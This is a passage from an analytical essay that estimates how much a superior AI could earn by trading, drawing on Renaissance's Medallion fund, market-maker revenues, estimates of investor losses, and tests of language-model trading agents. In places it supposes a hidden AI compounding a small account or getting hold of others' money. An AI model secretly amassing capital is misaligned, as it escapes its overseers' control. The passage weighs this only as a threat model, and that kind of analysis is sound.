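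A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, or about $26 million per trading day. If Renaissance had left $10 billion in the fund and somehow kept earning 66% on all of it, the fund would have held about $1.6 trillion after ten years. With the payouts, the fund stays at $10 billion and the owners receive $66 billion over the same ten years, in roughly equal yearly amounts. The owners can invest the payouts somewhere else, but Rekenthaler (2017) points out in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* that the returns there will probably be much worse.

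The Labor Department notice allows a rough check on the $6.6 billion. Renaissance's latest performance fee from the Medallion funds was about $891 million. Such fees were roughly 36% of the profits, so the funds had made about $2.5 billion in the period. Renaissance calculates these fees every half year. If this one covered half a year, Medallion was making around $5 billion a year in 2011.

The 2024 result is harder to interpret because the 30% return could be before or after fees. If it was before fees, the fund made $3.6 billion. If it was what investors kept after paying the full fees, the return before fees was about 59% and the profit about $7 billion. The fund has one of the best records in history, but it has grown by less than a fifth since 2011.

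### How small an edge?

Nobody outside Renaissance knows the size of Medallion's edge. The closest thing to a published number comes from Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm with Peter Brown. According to Zuckerman's book, Mercer told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades, and that this was enough to make billions.

Such a slight advantage could produce steady profits over many bets. In a million bets of equal size, someone who is right 50.75% of the time wins 15,000 more bets than they lose. If the bets are independent, luck typically shifts that number by only about 1,000, so losing money overall is practically impossible. Real trades aren't independent, as Medallion's losses in August 2007 showed. Other computer-driven funds with similar holdings had to sell in a hurry, and Medallion lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of its value, within days. Its managers were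 close to selling too when prices recovered.

A win rate of 50.75% might not be enough to earn billions. If it describes one-day forecasts on US shares with a volatility of 2%, the edge is only 0.038% per trade. With 2025 trading volume and *Y* at 1, the profit formula then gives about $12 million a year, which is several hundred times too little even before counting the price impact of closing the positions.

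So either the formula is badly wrong or Mercer's figure, which comes secondhand from a remark to a friend, doesn't mean what it seems to. Mercer may have been counting trades after costs. A trader at the most profitable size keeps only a third of the edge, so the edge before costs would be three times as large, and the profit 27 times as large, or about $330 million. A *Y* of 0.5 would raise that to $1.3 billion. Medallion also trades futures, bonds and foreign shares. The fund presumably trades more where its edge is larger, and because profit grows with the cube of the edge, a minority of unusually good forecasts could bring in most of the money without raising the average win rate much.

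The fund's turnover suggests a larger edge. Medallion's share positions are generally 4 or 5 times its investors' capital, according to the Department of Labor notice, so $10 billion of capital supports perhaps $45 billion of positions. Teitelbaum reports that the fund turned over its holdings dozens of times a year. If that means 50 times, Medallion buys about $9 billion of securities per trading day and keeps about 0.3% of that as profit. A trader with a 0.5% edge in every US share, who pays as much to exit a position as to enter it, would buy about $17 billion a day and make $7.2 billion a year under the formula. These numbers are close enough to be consistent with the square-root law, but they don't confirm it, because "dozens" is vague and the calculation combines figures from different years.

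Some of Renaissance's early edge was simple. Standard & Poor's options and futures stopped trading 15 minutes apart, and the firm made money from the difference for a while. Opportunities like that disappeared as more mathematicians came into the business. Brown told a conference in 2013 that strong signals that made sense would have been traded away long ago, so the firm looked for large numbers of weak ones. His example was that the French stock market was slightly less likely to rise when it was cloudy in Paris. The firm had about 90 people with doctorates and 10,000 processors searching for such signals at the time. Even so, the group trading shares needed four years to get its system working.

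A better AI could speed up this work a great deal, testing more candidate signals with fewer mathematicians. But profit wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of signals, because weak signals often overlap. Simons described having to work out whether each new idea was really new or already somewhere in the system.

### The same firm's slower funds

Renaissance also manages money for outsiders through the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), which it opened in August 2005. RIEF and Medallion make a nearly ideal comparison because the same company runs both, using much of the same knowledge, but they trade at different speeds. RIEF holds its shares for months or longer, and Simons thought it could in theory manage $100 billion. By September 2007 it had $25.6 billion, more than four times as much as Medallion, and had returned 12.8% a year. From the end of 1989 through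 2006, Medallion had returned 38.5% a year after its much higher fees.

In 2009 Medallion gained 41% after fees while RIEF lost money for the third year in a row, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010). Clients evidently left, because by April 2011 all the client funds together held only $5.8 billion, a little over half as much as Medallion. The client funds recovered to about $26 billion by 2016, and RIEF alone reached nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 before falling below $20 billion, according to Institutional Investor. In 2018 RIEF made 8.5% and a second outside fund, Institutional Diversified Alpha, made 3.2%, while Medallion made 76% before fees.

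The outside funds can also be volatile. RIEF gained 12.65% in November 2025 but was still up only 2.34% for the year (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*). The funds have done better in 2026, with RIEF up 12.3% and Diversified Alpha up 22.4% through October (Hedgeweek, *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*).

The usual explanation for the outside funds is that Medallion's strategy has a small capacity and couldn't absorb clients' money as well. Several other explanations are possible.

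Fees can't explain the difference, because Medallion charges far more than the outside funds and still earns more after fees. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. Medallion had no losing quarter between early 1999 and September 2007, a run of about 34 quarters. A fund with a 70% chance of a gain each quarter would have such a run about once in 185,000 attempts, and far fewer than 185,000 hedge funds have ever existed. RIEF's poor start could owe more to luck, since its first few years included a financial crisis.

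Borrowing explains much of the gap in percentages. A profit of $6.6 billion on $40 billion to $50 billion of positions is a return of 13% to 17%. Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook how much Medallion gains from plentiful, cheap loans. But banks lend on such terms because the fund's returns are so steady, and a fund whose returns swing like RIEF's couldn't safely borrow as much. Borrowing also doesn't explain the payouts. If there were room for more positions, the owners could leave their profits in the fund and buy them. They could also use the profits to borrow less, which would make the fund safer, but they take the money out instead.

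The funds also have different goals. RIEF buys different investments from Medallion for different reasons, so the gap between their returns doesn't measure how quickly Medallion's returns would fall if the fund grew. A more cynical explanation is that Renaissance's staff keep the best signals for themselves. They may well do so, but this would only make sense if the signals had limited capacity. If Medallion's strategy could absorb another $50 billion without lowering its returns, sharing it would cost the staff nothing and bring them billions in fees.

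The payouts are the best evidence that Medallion's capacity is limited, stronger than the comparison with RIEF. The people who decide the fund's size own it and know its trading costs exactly. Year after year, they have taken money out of an investment earning more than 60% before fees and put it where it earns less.

Despite its data and talent, Renaissance doesn't seem to have found a large edge over longer periods, where it could invest far more money. RIEF returned 22.7% in 2024, or roughly $4 billion on its assets. That may have matched Medallion's profit in dollars, but the S&P 500 rose 23% that year, so an index fund of the same size would have earned about as much. A trader hoping to make hundreds of billions of dollars would probably need good forecasts over months, and Medallion's success isn't evidence that anyone can make them.

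### Firms that earn more

A consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper thought Medallion should be compared with high-speed trading firms such as Hudson River Trading rather than with investment funds. In the consultant's view, these firms are technology businesses that need some capital but not a lot, so their percentage returns on capital always look spectacular, and their profit in dollars is a more useful measure.

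Jane Street, a New York market maker, ranks above Medallion by that measure. It had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan Chase, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. By mid-August 2026 it had passed $40 billion for the year. The 2025 figure works out to $157 million per trading day, about six times Medallion's $26 million.

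The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because Jane Street still has to pay its staff and other expenses out of its revenue. It also employs a few thousand people, compared with about 300 at Renaissance, and uses a lot of borrowed money. In August 2026 it was issuing $14.6 billion of bonds, partly to replace older loans.

Some of the revenue comes from activities other than market making. It includes gains on long-term investments, and Jane Street was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The firm also bets on which way prices will go, and in July 2026 wrong bets on Asian shares contributed to a $15 billion loss. It isn't clear how much each activity brings in, but a crude calculation suggests that spreads on US shares can't account for most of the revenue. If every US share had the 0.04% spread of the $50 share in the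 earlier example, and one firm took one side of every trade and earned half the spread each time, it would take in about $55 billion a year. Jane Street handles only part of that trading, and the spreads on the most heavily traded shares are narrower. The rest of its revenue has to come from other markets, such as bonds and options, and from holding positions that gain value.

Still, market making helps explain how one firm can earn so much more than Medallion. When other traders pay price impact, a market maker collects part of it, so its revenue grows with how much others want to trade. An AI that could tell informed customers from uninformed ones would be very valuable to a market maker, but its owner would need exchange connections, lenders and trading partners around the world, all of whom would see its trading activity.

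Several large hedge funds also make more dollars than Medallion probably did in 2024, using much more capital. Institutional Investor's *D.E. Shaw Tops a 2024 Hedge Fund Ranking* gives estimates of what they earned for their investors that year:

| Firm | Gain for investors in 2024 |
|---|---|
| D.E. Shaw | $11.1 billion |
| Millennium | $9.4 billion |
| Citadel | $9.0 billion |

Millennium had $74 billion under management, so its gain was about 13% of its assets. Citadel has made more for its investors than any other hedge fund firm in the ranking, about $83 billion since 1990. Citadel Securities, a separate market maker with the same founder, made nearly $10 billion in trading revenue in 2024.

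Citadel and Millennium divide their money among many teams, each with its own strategy. A firm organized like this can keep growing even when its existing strategies can't profitably use more money, as long as it can find new ones that don't depend on the same trades. Running many strategies at once would be the natural way past Medallion's limit for someone whose AI is ahead of everyone else's, and copying an AI is easier than hiring portfolio managers. The best results so far suggest that one firm can make between $5 billion and $40 billion a year in markets. The upper end involved a good deal of risk and included some very successful investments in AI companies.

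### Trading money turned into AI

One trading firm has already used its profits to build a leading AI developer. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund company in Hangzhou, China, that used machine learning to trade Chinese shares. It built its own computing centers for this work. The larger one, finished in 2021, cost about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) and had around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States stopped exporting to China the following year. In 2023 Liang started DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money instead of venture capital. DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models in January 2025, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

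Medallion, at $6.6 billion a year, would earn the price of that computing center in about six trading days. High-Flyer had far less money to spend, because most of the profits in a fund like High-Flyer belong to its clients, and the managers can spend only their fees and the gains on their own stake. The computers were also useful for trading, so the fund had a reason to buy them before DeepSeek existed. Training the most advanced models has since become much more expensive, so a fund of High-Flyer's size would find it harder to pay for a competitive AI developer today.

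## How much is there to win in all markets together?

The most successful trading firms make between $5 billion and $40 billion a year. Someone with an AI lead could run many strategies in many markets at once and might hope for far more. Those profits would come from other traders' losses, so adding up the losses gives a rough idea of how much there is to win.

### What individuals lose

The most complete count is *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009), which covers every investor's trades in Taiwan's stock market from 1995 to 1999. It compares how shares did after individuals bought them with how shares did after individuals sold them. Individuals as a group lost 3.8 percentage points of return a year by trading, equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product (GDP), while institutions gained 1.5 points. Nearly all of the individuals'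 trading losses came from aggressive orders, which trade at once at whatever price is on offer. Commissions and transaction taxes took about two thirds of the 2.2%, so roughly 0.7% of GDP went to better traders.

India's market regulator has newer figures in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, by Patankar and Rath (2026). The figures cover everyone who traded share derivatives in India, where most individuals buy options that expire within days. In the year to March 2026, individuals lost about ₹722 billion before costs, or $8.2 billion at 88 rupees to the dollar, and paid roughly another $2.8 billion in brokerage, taxes and other costs. Every other large group made money, and their gains add up to the individuals' losses.

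Firms trading with their own money made $5.1 billion of those gains, and the ten busiest took about three quarters of that. So ten firms collected nearly half of what individuals lost. Among all such firms and foreign funds, those that trade with algorithms made almost all the profit. A newcomer with a better AI would therefore have to take most of its money from traders who now lose to other algorithms, though the Indian case also suggests that a few superior traders can win a large share of a market.

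India's losses are about 0.2% of its GDP. If individuals everywhere lost at that rate, the world total would be around $240 billion a year, and at Taiwan's rate it would be more than $800 billion. Both totals are probably too high for individuals, because people in these two markets traded unusually heavily. But they leave out losses by companies, pension funds and governments, and the estimate based on India's rate also leaves out losses on ordinary shares.

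### Fees, spreads and races

French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, estimated what investors spend trying to beat the US stock market. He added the cost of trading to the fees of mutual funds, hedge funds and institutional managers, then subtracted what investors would pay if they all held index funds. The difference averaged 0.67% of the value of US shares a year from 1980 to 2006, and in 2006 it was $101.8 billion.

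Most of French's total is fees, and a trader can't win a mutual fund's management fee by trading against the fund. French deliberately left out money that one investor loses to another, because such a transfer costs society nothing. Of that total, a trader could compete only for what brokers and market makers earned from trading. They earned about 0.21% of the market in 2006, or $32 billion, and some of that was commission.

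French also checked whether index investors lose money to better traders. Before fees, Vanguard's fund for the whole US market trailed the market by only 0.04% a year, and the cash it held more than explained the gap. People who rarely trade can lose little to better traders, so most of the money in index funds is outside the pool.

A small part of the pool goes to whoever is fastest. When the price of a stock index future jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date, and trading firms race to accept them before their owners can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only the winner of a race, the messages include orders that arrived too late, so the researchers could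 see who had lost.

One study found that trading firms raced to act first on the same price move about once a minute in each of the 100 largest British shares. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and earned around £2. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. Extrapolated to shares worldwide, the winnings came to about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), and they are probably larger now. The races cost 0.42 cents per $100 traded. The same rate on 2025's US volume would be nearly $12 billion, although American shares may well differ from British ones. Futures, bonds and currencies would add more. Better forecasting wouldn't help an AI much here, because everyone in a race already knows which way the price is going.

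### What hedge funds gain

The largest figure that people quote is the $543 billion that hedge funds made for their investors in 2025, after fees. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025* reports this estimate by the investment firm LCH Investments. The 2025 gain was a record, and nearly a quarter of all the money the industry has ever earned for its clients.

Much of that money didn't come from having an edge. The biggest winner, TCI, made $18.9 billion in a year when shares did very well, and Institutional Investor describes its fund as essentially a concentrated portfolio of shares that it expects to rise.

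We can roughly estimate how much was edge. LCH's figures imply that hedge funds managed about $4.4 trillion. That money would have earned $180 billion in government debt paying 4%. French estimated that hedge funds' returns moved as if 19% of their money were in US shares and 11% in emerging markets. If that still held in 2025, when US shares returned about 18% and emerging markets about a third, those holdings would account for another $260 billion. That leaves about $100 billion as edge.

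Fees have to be added back, because that money also came out of markets. From 1969 to 2024, hedge funds kept about half of their trading profits as fees, according to The Star's *Hedge funds have charged almost US$2 trillion in fees since 1969* (2025). French found that funds trading US shares charged an average of 4.26% of assets a year between 1996 and 2007. At that rate, which is probably too high today, fees in 2025 would have been $190 billion, and the edge before fees a little under $300 billion. French's estimates are old and the result could easily be wrong by $100 billion, but hedge funds clearly did not win $543 billion from other traders.

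These totals can't be added together because they overlap. A dollar that an Indian options buyer loses to a foreign hedge fund appears as a loss in the regulator's study and as a gain in LCH's. French's total includes hedge fund fees, which come out of the same trading gains, and market makers' earnings, which include some winnings from races. The hedge fund total also leaves out firms that trade their own money, such as Jane Street, which had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025. The estimates seem most consistent with a pool in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A trader making $25 billion would be taking about a tenth of it.

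### Why the pool changes size

People who keep losing may stop trading. About 4.6 million of the 10.6 million Indians who traded share derivatives in the year to March 2025 didn't trade them the following year, and the number of new entrants fell by 40%. Individuals' losses before costs fell by 26%.

However, losing may not be what drove people out. The regulator also restricted weekly options and raised the minimum contract size during this period. According to the official summary reprinted in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), between 86% and 89% of those about to quit in any given quarter had lost money. About 85% of all quarterly results were losses, so the people who quit had done hardly any worse than traders overall. Among traders who carried on after losing two years in a row, around 90% lost again, so it seems that another trader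 could profit from their losses for quite a while.

Individuals directly held 47.9% of US shares in 1980 but 21.5% in 2007, as they moved their money into funds. French concludes that if individuals' mistakes are a source of profit, a growing number of professionals has been competing to profit from fewer mistakes.

Market makers also respond. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modeled how in 1985. Suppose a share is worth either $49 or $51, with equal odds, and a market maker doesn't know which. A fraction μ of its orders come from informed traders, who do know. The rest come from noise traders, who buy or sell at random. Informed traders buy only if the share is worth $51, so after a buy order

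P(worth $51 | buy) = (1 + μ)/2

Competition forces the market maker to sell at the value it expects given that somebody wants to buy, which is $50 + μ × $1. Likewise, it buys at $50 − μ × $1. The spread is 2 cents if 1% of orders are informed and 20 cents if 10% are.

When a share μ of orders is informed, each informed order earns $1 minus μ dollars, and each noise trader loses μ dollars. With 10 informed orders in every 100, the informed traders make 10 × $0.90 = $9, which is what the other 90 lose at 10 cents each. With 50 informed orders, they make $25. With 90, they make only $9 again, because only ten noise traders are left to lose money. So even if the noise traders never react, an AI that sent a large enough share of all orders would reduce its own total profit.

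Real noise traders can wait, trade less or stop trading, which raises the informed share of orders and widens the spread again. Glosten and Milgrom showed that in bad cases the market can shut down. The market maker also learns from each order. If 10% of orders are informed, ten more buys than sells raise its estimate of the share's value to about $50.76. By then, a trader who buys in small pieces has lost three quarters of its advantage.

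The market maker doesn't need to know who is informed, since it can see how often prices move against it after a trade and charge everyone more to cover the losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending speed races would lower other investors' trading costs by 17%, because market makers would no longer have to charge for the risk of being too slow.

More rivals also mean a smaller share of the winnings for each trader. The number of foreign funds trading Indian share derivatives by algorithm grew from 306 to 372 in two years. In the second of those years, the trading profits of foreign funds as a group fell by 55%, while those of firms trading their own money fell by only 3%. Copying alone can't explain the foreign funds' drop, since there was also less money to win, but the newcomers evidently didn't take much from the leading firms.

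### What nobody has won yet

Past losses don't put a firm limit on what a better trader could win, because there are mispricings that no trader has yet exploited. Suppose a share sells for $50, and research that nobody has done would show it to be worth $55. Today's sellers lose $5 and today's buyers gain $5, but both are equally ignorant, so over many trades each group's gains and losses cancel out and a study would find no loser. If an AI did the research, it would always be among the buyers, and everyone else would lose steadily because they still lacked that information.

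Large mispricings that take months to correct could be worth a great deal. If every US share were mispriced by 5% and an AI could tell in which direction, it could earn at most about $115 billion from correcting them all, according to the capacity formula. To do that, it would need $6.9 trillion of positions, far more than any trader could finance. It would also have to trade several days' volume in every share, and nobody has tested the square-root law on trades that large. With $500 billion of positions, it would earn about $20 billion.

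But it could do this only once. After the AI has corrected the wrong prices it finds, it can earn only from new mistakes, and nobody knows how quickly other people will make them. The AI could therefore earn the most in its first year or two of trading.

Bets on currencies, credit or whole sectors can also take much more money than fast trading in single shares. In September 1992, the fund run by George Soros bet about $10 billion that the pound would fall. Britain had promised to keep the pound above a fixed rate against the German mark, so the Bank of England had to buy pounds at that rate from anyone who wanted to sell. On September 16 the government gave up, the pound dropped sharply, and the fund made about $1 billion. Selling $10 billion of a currency would normally push its price down before the seller had finished, but the Bank of England was holding the price up, so the fund's profit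 on each pound sold didn't shrink in the usual way as its bet grew.

John Paulson's hedge fund firm found something similar in the American housing market. It bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond defaults, on bonds backed by risky home loans. Protecting $100 of these bonds often cost only about a dollar a year, because many banks and investors thought defaults were unlikely and wanted the steady income. From essentially this one idea, the firm made about $15 billion in 2007 and several billion more the next year. That is more than twice what Medallion makes in a typical year.

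Chances like these are rare. Paulson never found another one as good, and one of his main funds lost about half its value in 2011. An AI might find more of them than people do, but it would still have trouble relying on them. Suppose it makes one big bet a year, wins or loses the same amount each time, and is right 70% of the time. Its Sharpe ratio is then about 0.44, so it would need about 21 years for its expected results to be two standard deviations above what luck alone would produce. In any two consecutive years, it would have a 9% chance of losing both bets, which would leave it with a quarter of its money if it staked half of what it had each time.

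Timing adds to the danger. Anyone who bet against American housing two years too early paid for protection that whole time and got nothing back, and a trader using borrowed money might have run out before the crash. Medallion avoids this problem by making huge numbers of small bets, but that approach limits its total profit much more. An AI that could make fifty large, independent bets a year could earn more without relying on the timing of any one bet, but large bets often depend on the same few things, such as interest rates.

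### From $1 million to $1 trillion

At 2% a day, $1 million would grow to about $22 billion in two years and $3.2 trillion in three. The third year's growth is impossible if the pool is anywhere near the size estimated above, because the trader would have to win more than ten times what all traders now win from each other.

Suppose instead that the trader can never make more than $25 billion a year, or about $99 million a day. At 2% a day, it reaches that cap when it has about $5 billion, after some 430 trading days. From then on its wealth grows by $25 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion takes about another 40 years. The table shows how this changes with the cap.

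| Most the trader can make in a year | Wealth when growth turns linear | Trading days to get there | Further years to $100 billion | Further years to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | 267 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | 348 | 20 | 200 |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | 430 | 4 | 40 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 500 | 0.8 | 10 |
| $500 billion | $99 billion | 581 | almost none | 2 |

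The trader's fortune depends almost entirely on the cap. Raising the cap from $1 billion to $500 billion doubles the time spent compounding but cuts the remaining time to $1 trillion from a thousand years to two. Starting with $100 million instead of $1 million saves less than a year. The last row probably requires more profit than all traders now make from their edges combined, and the $100 billion row probably requires at least a third of that total.

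The daily return matters more than the starting sum. Medallion's 66% a year is about 0.2% per trading day, and at that rate a trader starting with $1 million would need more than 21 years to reach the $25 billion cap. A hidden AI with a small account and no more skill than Medallion would not be much of a threat for a long time, unless it could get hold of other people's money.

The table also leaves out any return on wealth beyond the trader's capacity. If that wealth earned 5% a year in ordinary investments, the 40 years would shrink to about 22. By then, a good part of the trader's income would come from those investments.

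### Compared with what AI developers spend

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, about 13 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Each company now sells more in a year than Jane Street earned from trading in 2025. For someone with a lead in AI, selling access to the AI looks like a faster way to bring in money than trading. Tegmark's fictional team reached a similar conclusion about its own products.

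Anthropic still had a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months. An accounting charge related to financing agreements made up $94 billion of that, which leaves about $10 billion of other losses. The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. A trader making $25 billion a year could pay a little over a third of that $70 billion, while Medallion's $6.6 billion would cover about five weeks of it. At $25 billion a year, paying the full $895.4 billion would take about 36 years.

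OpenAI's costs have grown just as quickly. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against $13 billion of revenue (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). A $25 billion trading profit would have more than covered that $21 billion gap. In 2026 the company is on track to use up $45 billion in cash (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026), and the same profit would cover just over half of it. Its plans for computing grew from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026), an increase equal to about ten years of trading profit at the $25 billion cap.

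Trading profits could still matter to a developer that wanted to avoid outside investors, or to a smaller group that already had a superior AI and needed money only to run it. A few billion dollars would pay for a lot of computing if the group didn't also have to serve hundreds of millions of customers. To match the leading developers' spending, the group would need to earn closer to $100 billion a year, which would mean taking a large part of what all other traders combined now win.

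## Has AI given anyone a trading edge so far?

For decades, trading firms have used software that learns from data, and some of the profits at Renaissance and High-Flyer surely come from it. General-purpose AI, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, is new, and anyone can rent it for a few dollars. The public tests of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think these models can beat the market by themselves. The most promising result comes from a test of a narrower task, estimating whether announced mergers will go through, which measured the quality of forecasts, not trading profits.

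### Tests on past prices

The cheapest way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past prices. Backtests of language models are unreliable because the models' training data may include what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares traded up about 318% the day after it announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model trained on text about the jump can "predict" it from the headline about the loan.

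Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much one model had memorized about past share prices. Given no market data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly guessed the direction of 75% of 20-day share price moves in 2022. For moves after its training data ended, its guesses had no clear relation to what happened. Being right about the next day's direction even 60% of the time would be worth billions of dollars a year in US shares, so a backtest on dates covered by the training data can make almost any strategy look excellent.

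A backtest can also use future information by mistake if its timing is careless. Many backtests match each headline to the closing price of the same date, although companies often publish their results after the close. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy after good earnings news and bet against the share after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when trades were made only after each headline was public. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trains models only on text from before a chosen date, also finds that later knowledge inflates measured returns, and *Profit Mirage* (2025) is named after this problem.

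Wang's main test controls for both kinds of leak. Six small and mid-size models from four companies each started with a simulated $100,000 and picked stocks once a week from 56 large US companies. The test covered the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, sometimes with company names and dates hidden. Each trade cost at least 0.05%, plus a charge for market impact that followed the square-root law. In 91 runs, no model showed a statistically significant edge, and the average edge was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range of −4.7% to +0.1%. In 2026, no model averaged more than 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1%.

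A single run is weak evidence, because the error on its edge is typically about 7 percentage points a year. The individual decisions are better evidence. Over 9,101 purchases and sales, the average decision did 0.10% worse than the market over the next five days, and the top of the 95% range was only +0.09%. The smallest edge considered earlier for US shares was 0.1%, which would earn at most about $0.2 billion a year. The models also preferred companies with good news, but their results were not measurably worse when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about other companies.

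*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, each from a different developer, on trading shares in large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. Each model had a simulated 1 million yuan and paid 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell. The researchers hid company names and dates, and checked that other models could rarely work them out. Most of the returns came from overall market movements and the broad types of shares the models held. One model's skill at choosing shares was near zero, and the other nine did worse. In a separate check, a model praised a share as a defensive blue chip when shown its ticker, but refused to trade in all 25 cases when shown the same numbers without the ticker.

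Hiding company names removes some knowledge that a trader could fairly use, such as what a company makes, and Zhu and colleagues gave their models no news. But Wang's runs with real names did no better, and neither study supports the impressive returns that other backtests report. Luck can also produce good returns in a clean backtest. Jiang and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 for Alpha-R1 over 12 months, which is 1.62 standard deviations above the result expected from luck alone and short of the usual threshold of two. Part of that return also came from a rising market.

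### Tests at live prices

Several groups have let models trade live, because a model can't have memorized future prices from its training data. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first round, in October and November 2025, six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. They could use leverage of up to 20 times and saw prices but no news, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

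The other four lost heavily, though reports disagree about the exact amounts. ForkLog reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished with $4,126, a loss of 59%, while Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the loss at 63%. The six accounts together lost nearly 30%. The contest had no benchmark, such as holding Bitcoin. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Google's Gemini made 238. Sina attributes part of Gemini's losses to fees and poor execution.

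In the second round, a few weeks later, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model traded under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each set. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across all four sets of rules and 35% under the set that let it see its rivals' results. Under that set, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

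Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader. One with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would, on average, finish two weeks only 0.4 standard deviations above the average result from luck alone, and would lose money about a third of the time. The 32 accounts also weren't independent, since they all traded the same few shares over the same two weeks. Even so, a model with a useful edge ought to have done better than this on average. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two of them.

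*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), from the company DX Research Group, describes a much larger record of 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. A single Qwen model made the decisions for every account, trading 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on jokes and fashion. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise nearly 5% to cover the cost of buying and selling it. The median account finished with 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

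The company's next system traded about a hundred kinds of futures from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. It lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do.

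Some of the agents' mistakes look fixable. They typically used five times leverage, however volatile the market was. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point within a day, but half of those ended in a loss. A mechanical rule for closing positions would have recovered about 0.39% per position. Switching to a better model might not help as much. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of the decisions with several leading models, they found no measurable difference in quality.

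### A better estimate of merger odds

The hedge fund firm Balyasny has a more encouraging result. When one company offers to buy another, the target's shares usually trade a little below the offer, because the deal might fail. Suppose the offer is $60, the shares would fall to $40 without it, and they now trade at $57. Ignoring interest and payment for risk, the market's implied chance of success is

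(57 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 85%

If the true chance is 95%, the shares are worth 0.95 × $60 + 0.05 × $40 = $59, and a buyer has an edge of $2, or 3.5%.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for estimating these odds. Twelve AI agents read documents such as merger agreements, regulatory filings and shareholder lists. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, further trained on 1,244 earlier deals, then turns their findings into probabilities. The researchers tested the system on 404 deals worth at least $1 billion each, in 42 countries, from February to December 2025. They excluded open web pages and used only models whose training data ended before the test period.

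They scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if good for shareholders, 0 if bad), giving good and bad outcomes equal total weight. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.151, much better than the 0.199 that the market's odds scored after a correction for systematic bias. The system's forecasts correlated only modestly with the market's, so it wasn't just copying the price.

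Jajal and colleagues don't report what anybody would have earned by trading on the forecasts. Only about 58 of the deals ended badly for shareholders, and those carry half the weight in the score. The market's odds are also partly guesswork, since nobody observes what the shares would be worth if the deal failed. Any edge from the system would probably be modest in dollars. A fund that put $20 million into each of the 404 deals and earned an extra 1% on each would make an extra $80 million or so, about three trading days' profit for Medallion at $6.6 billion a year.

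### Why good forecasters may not make money

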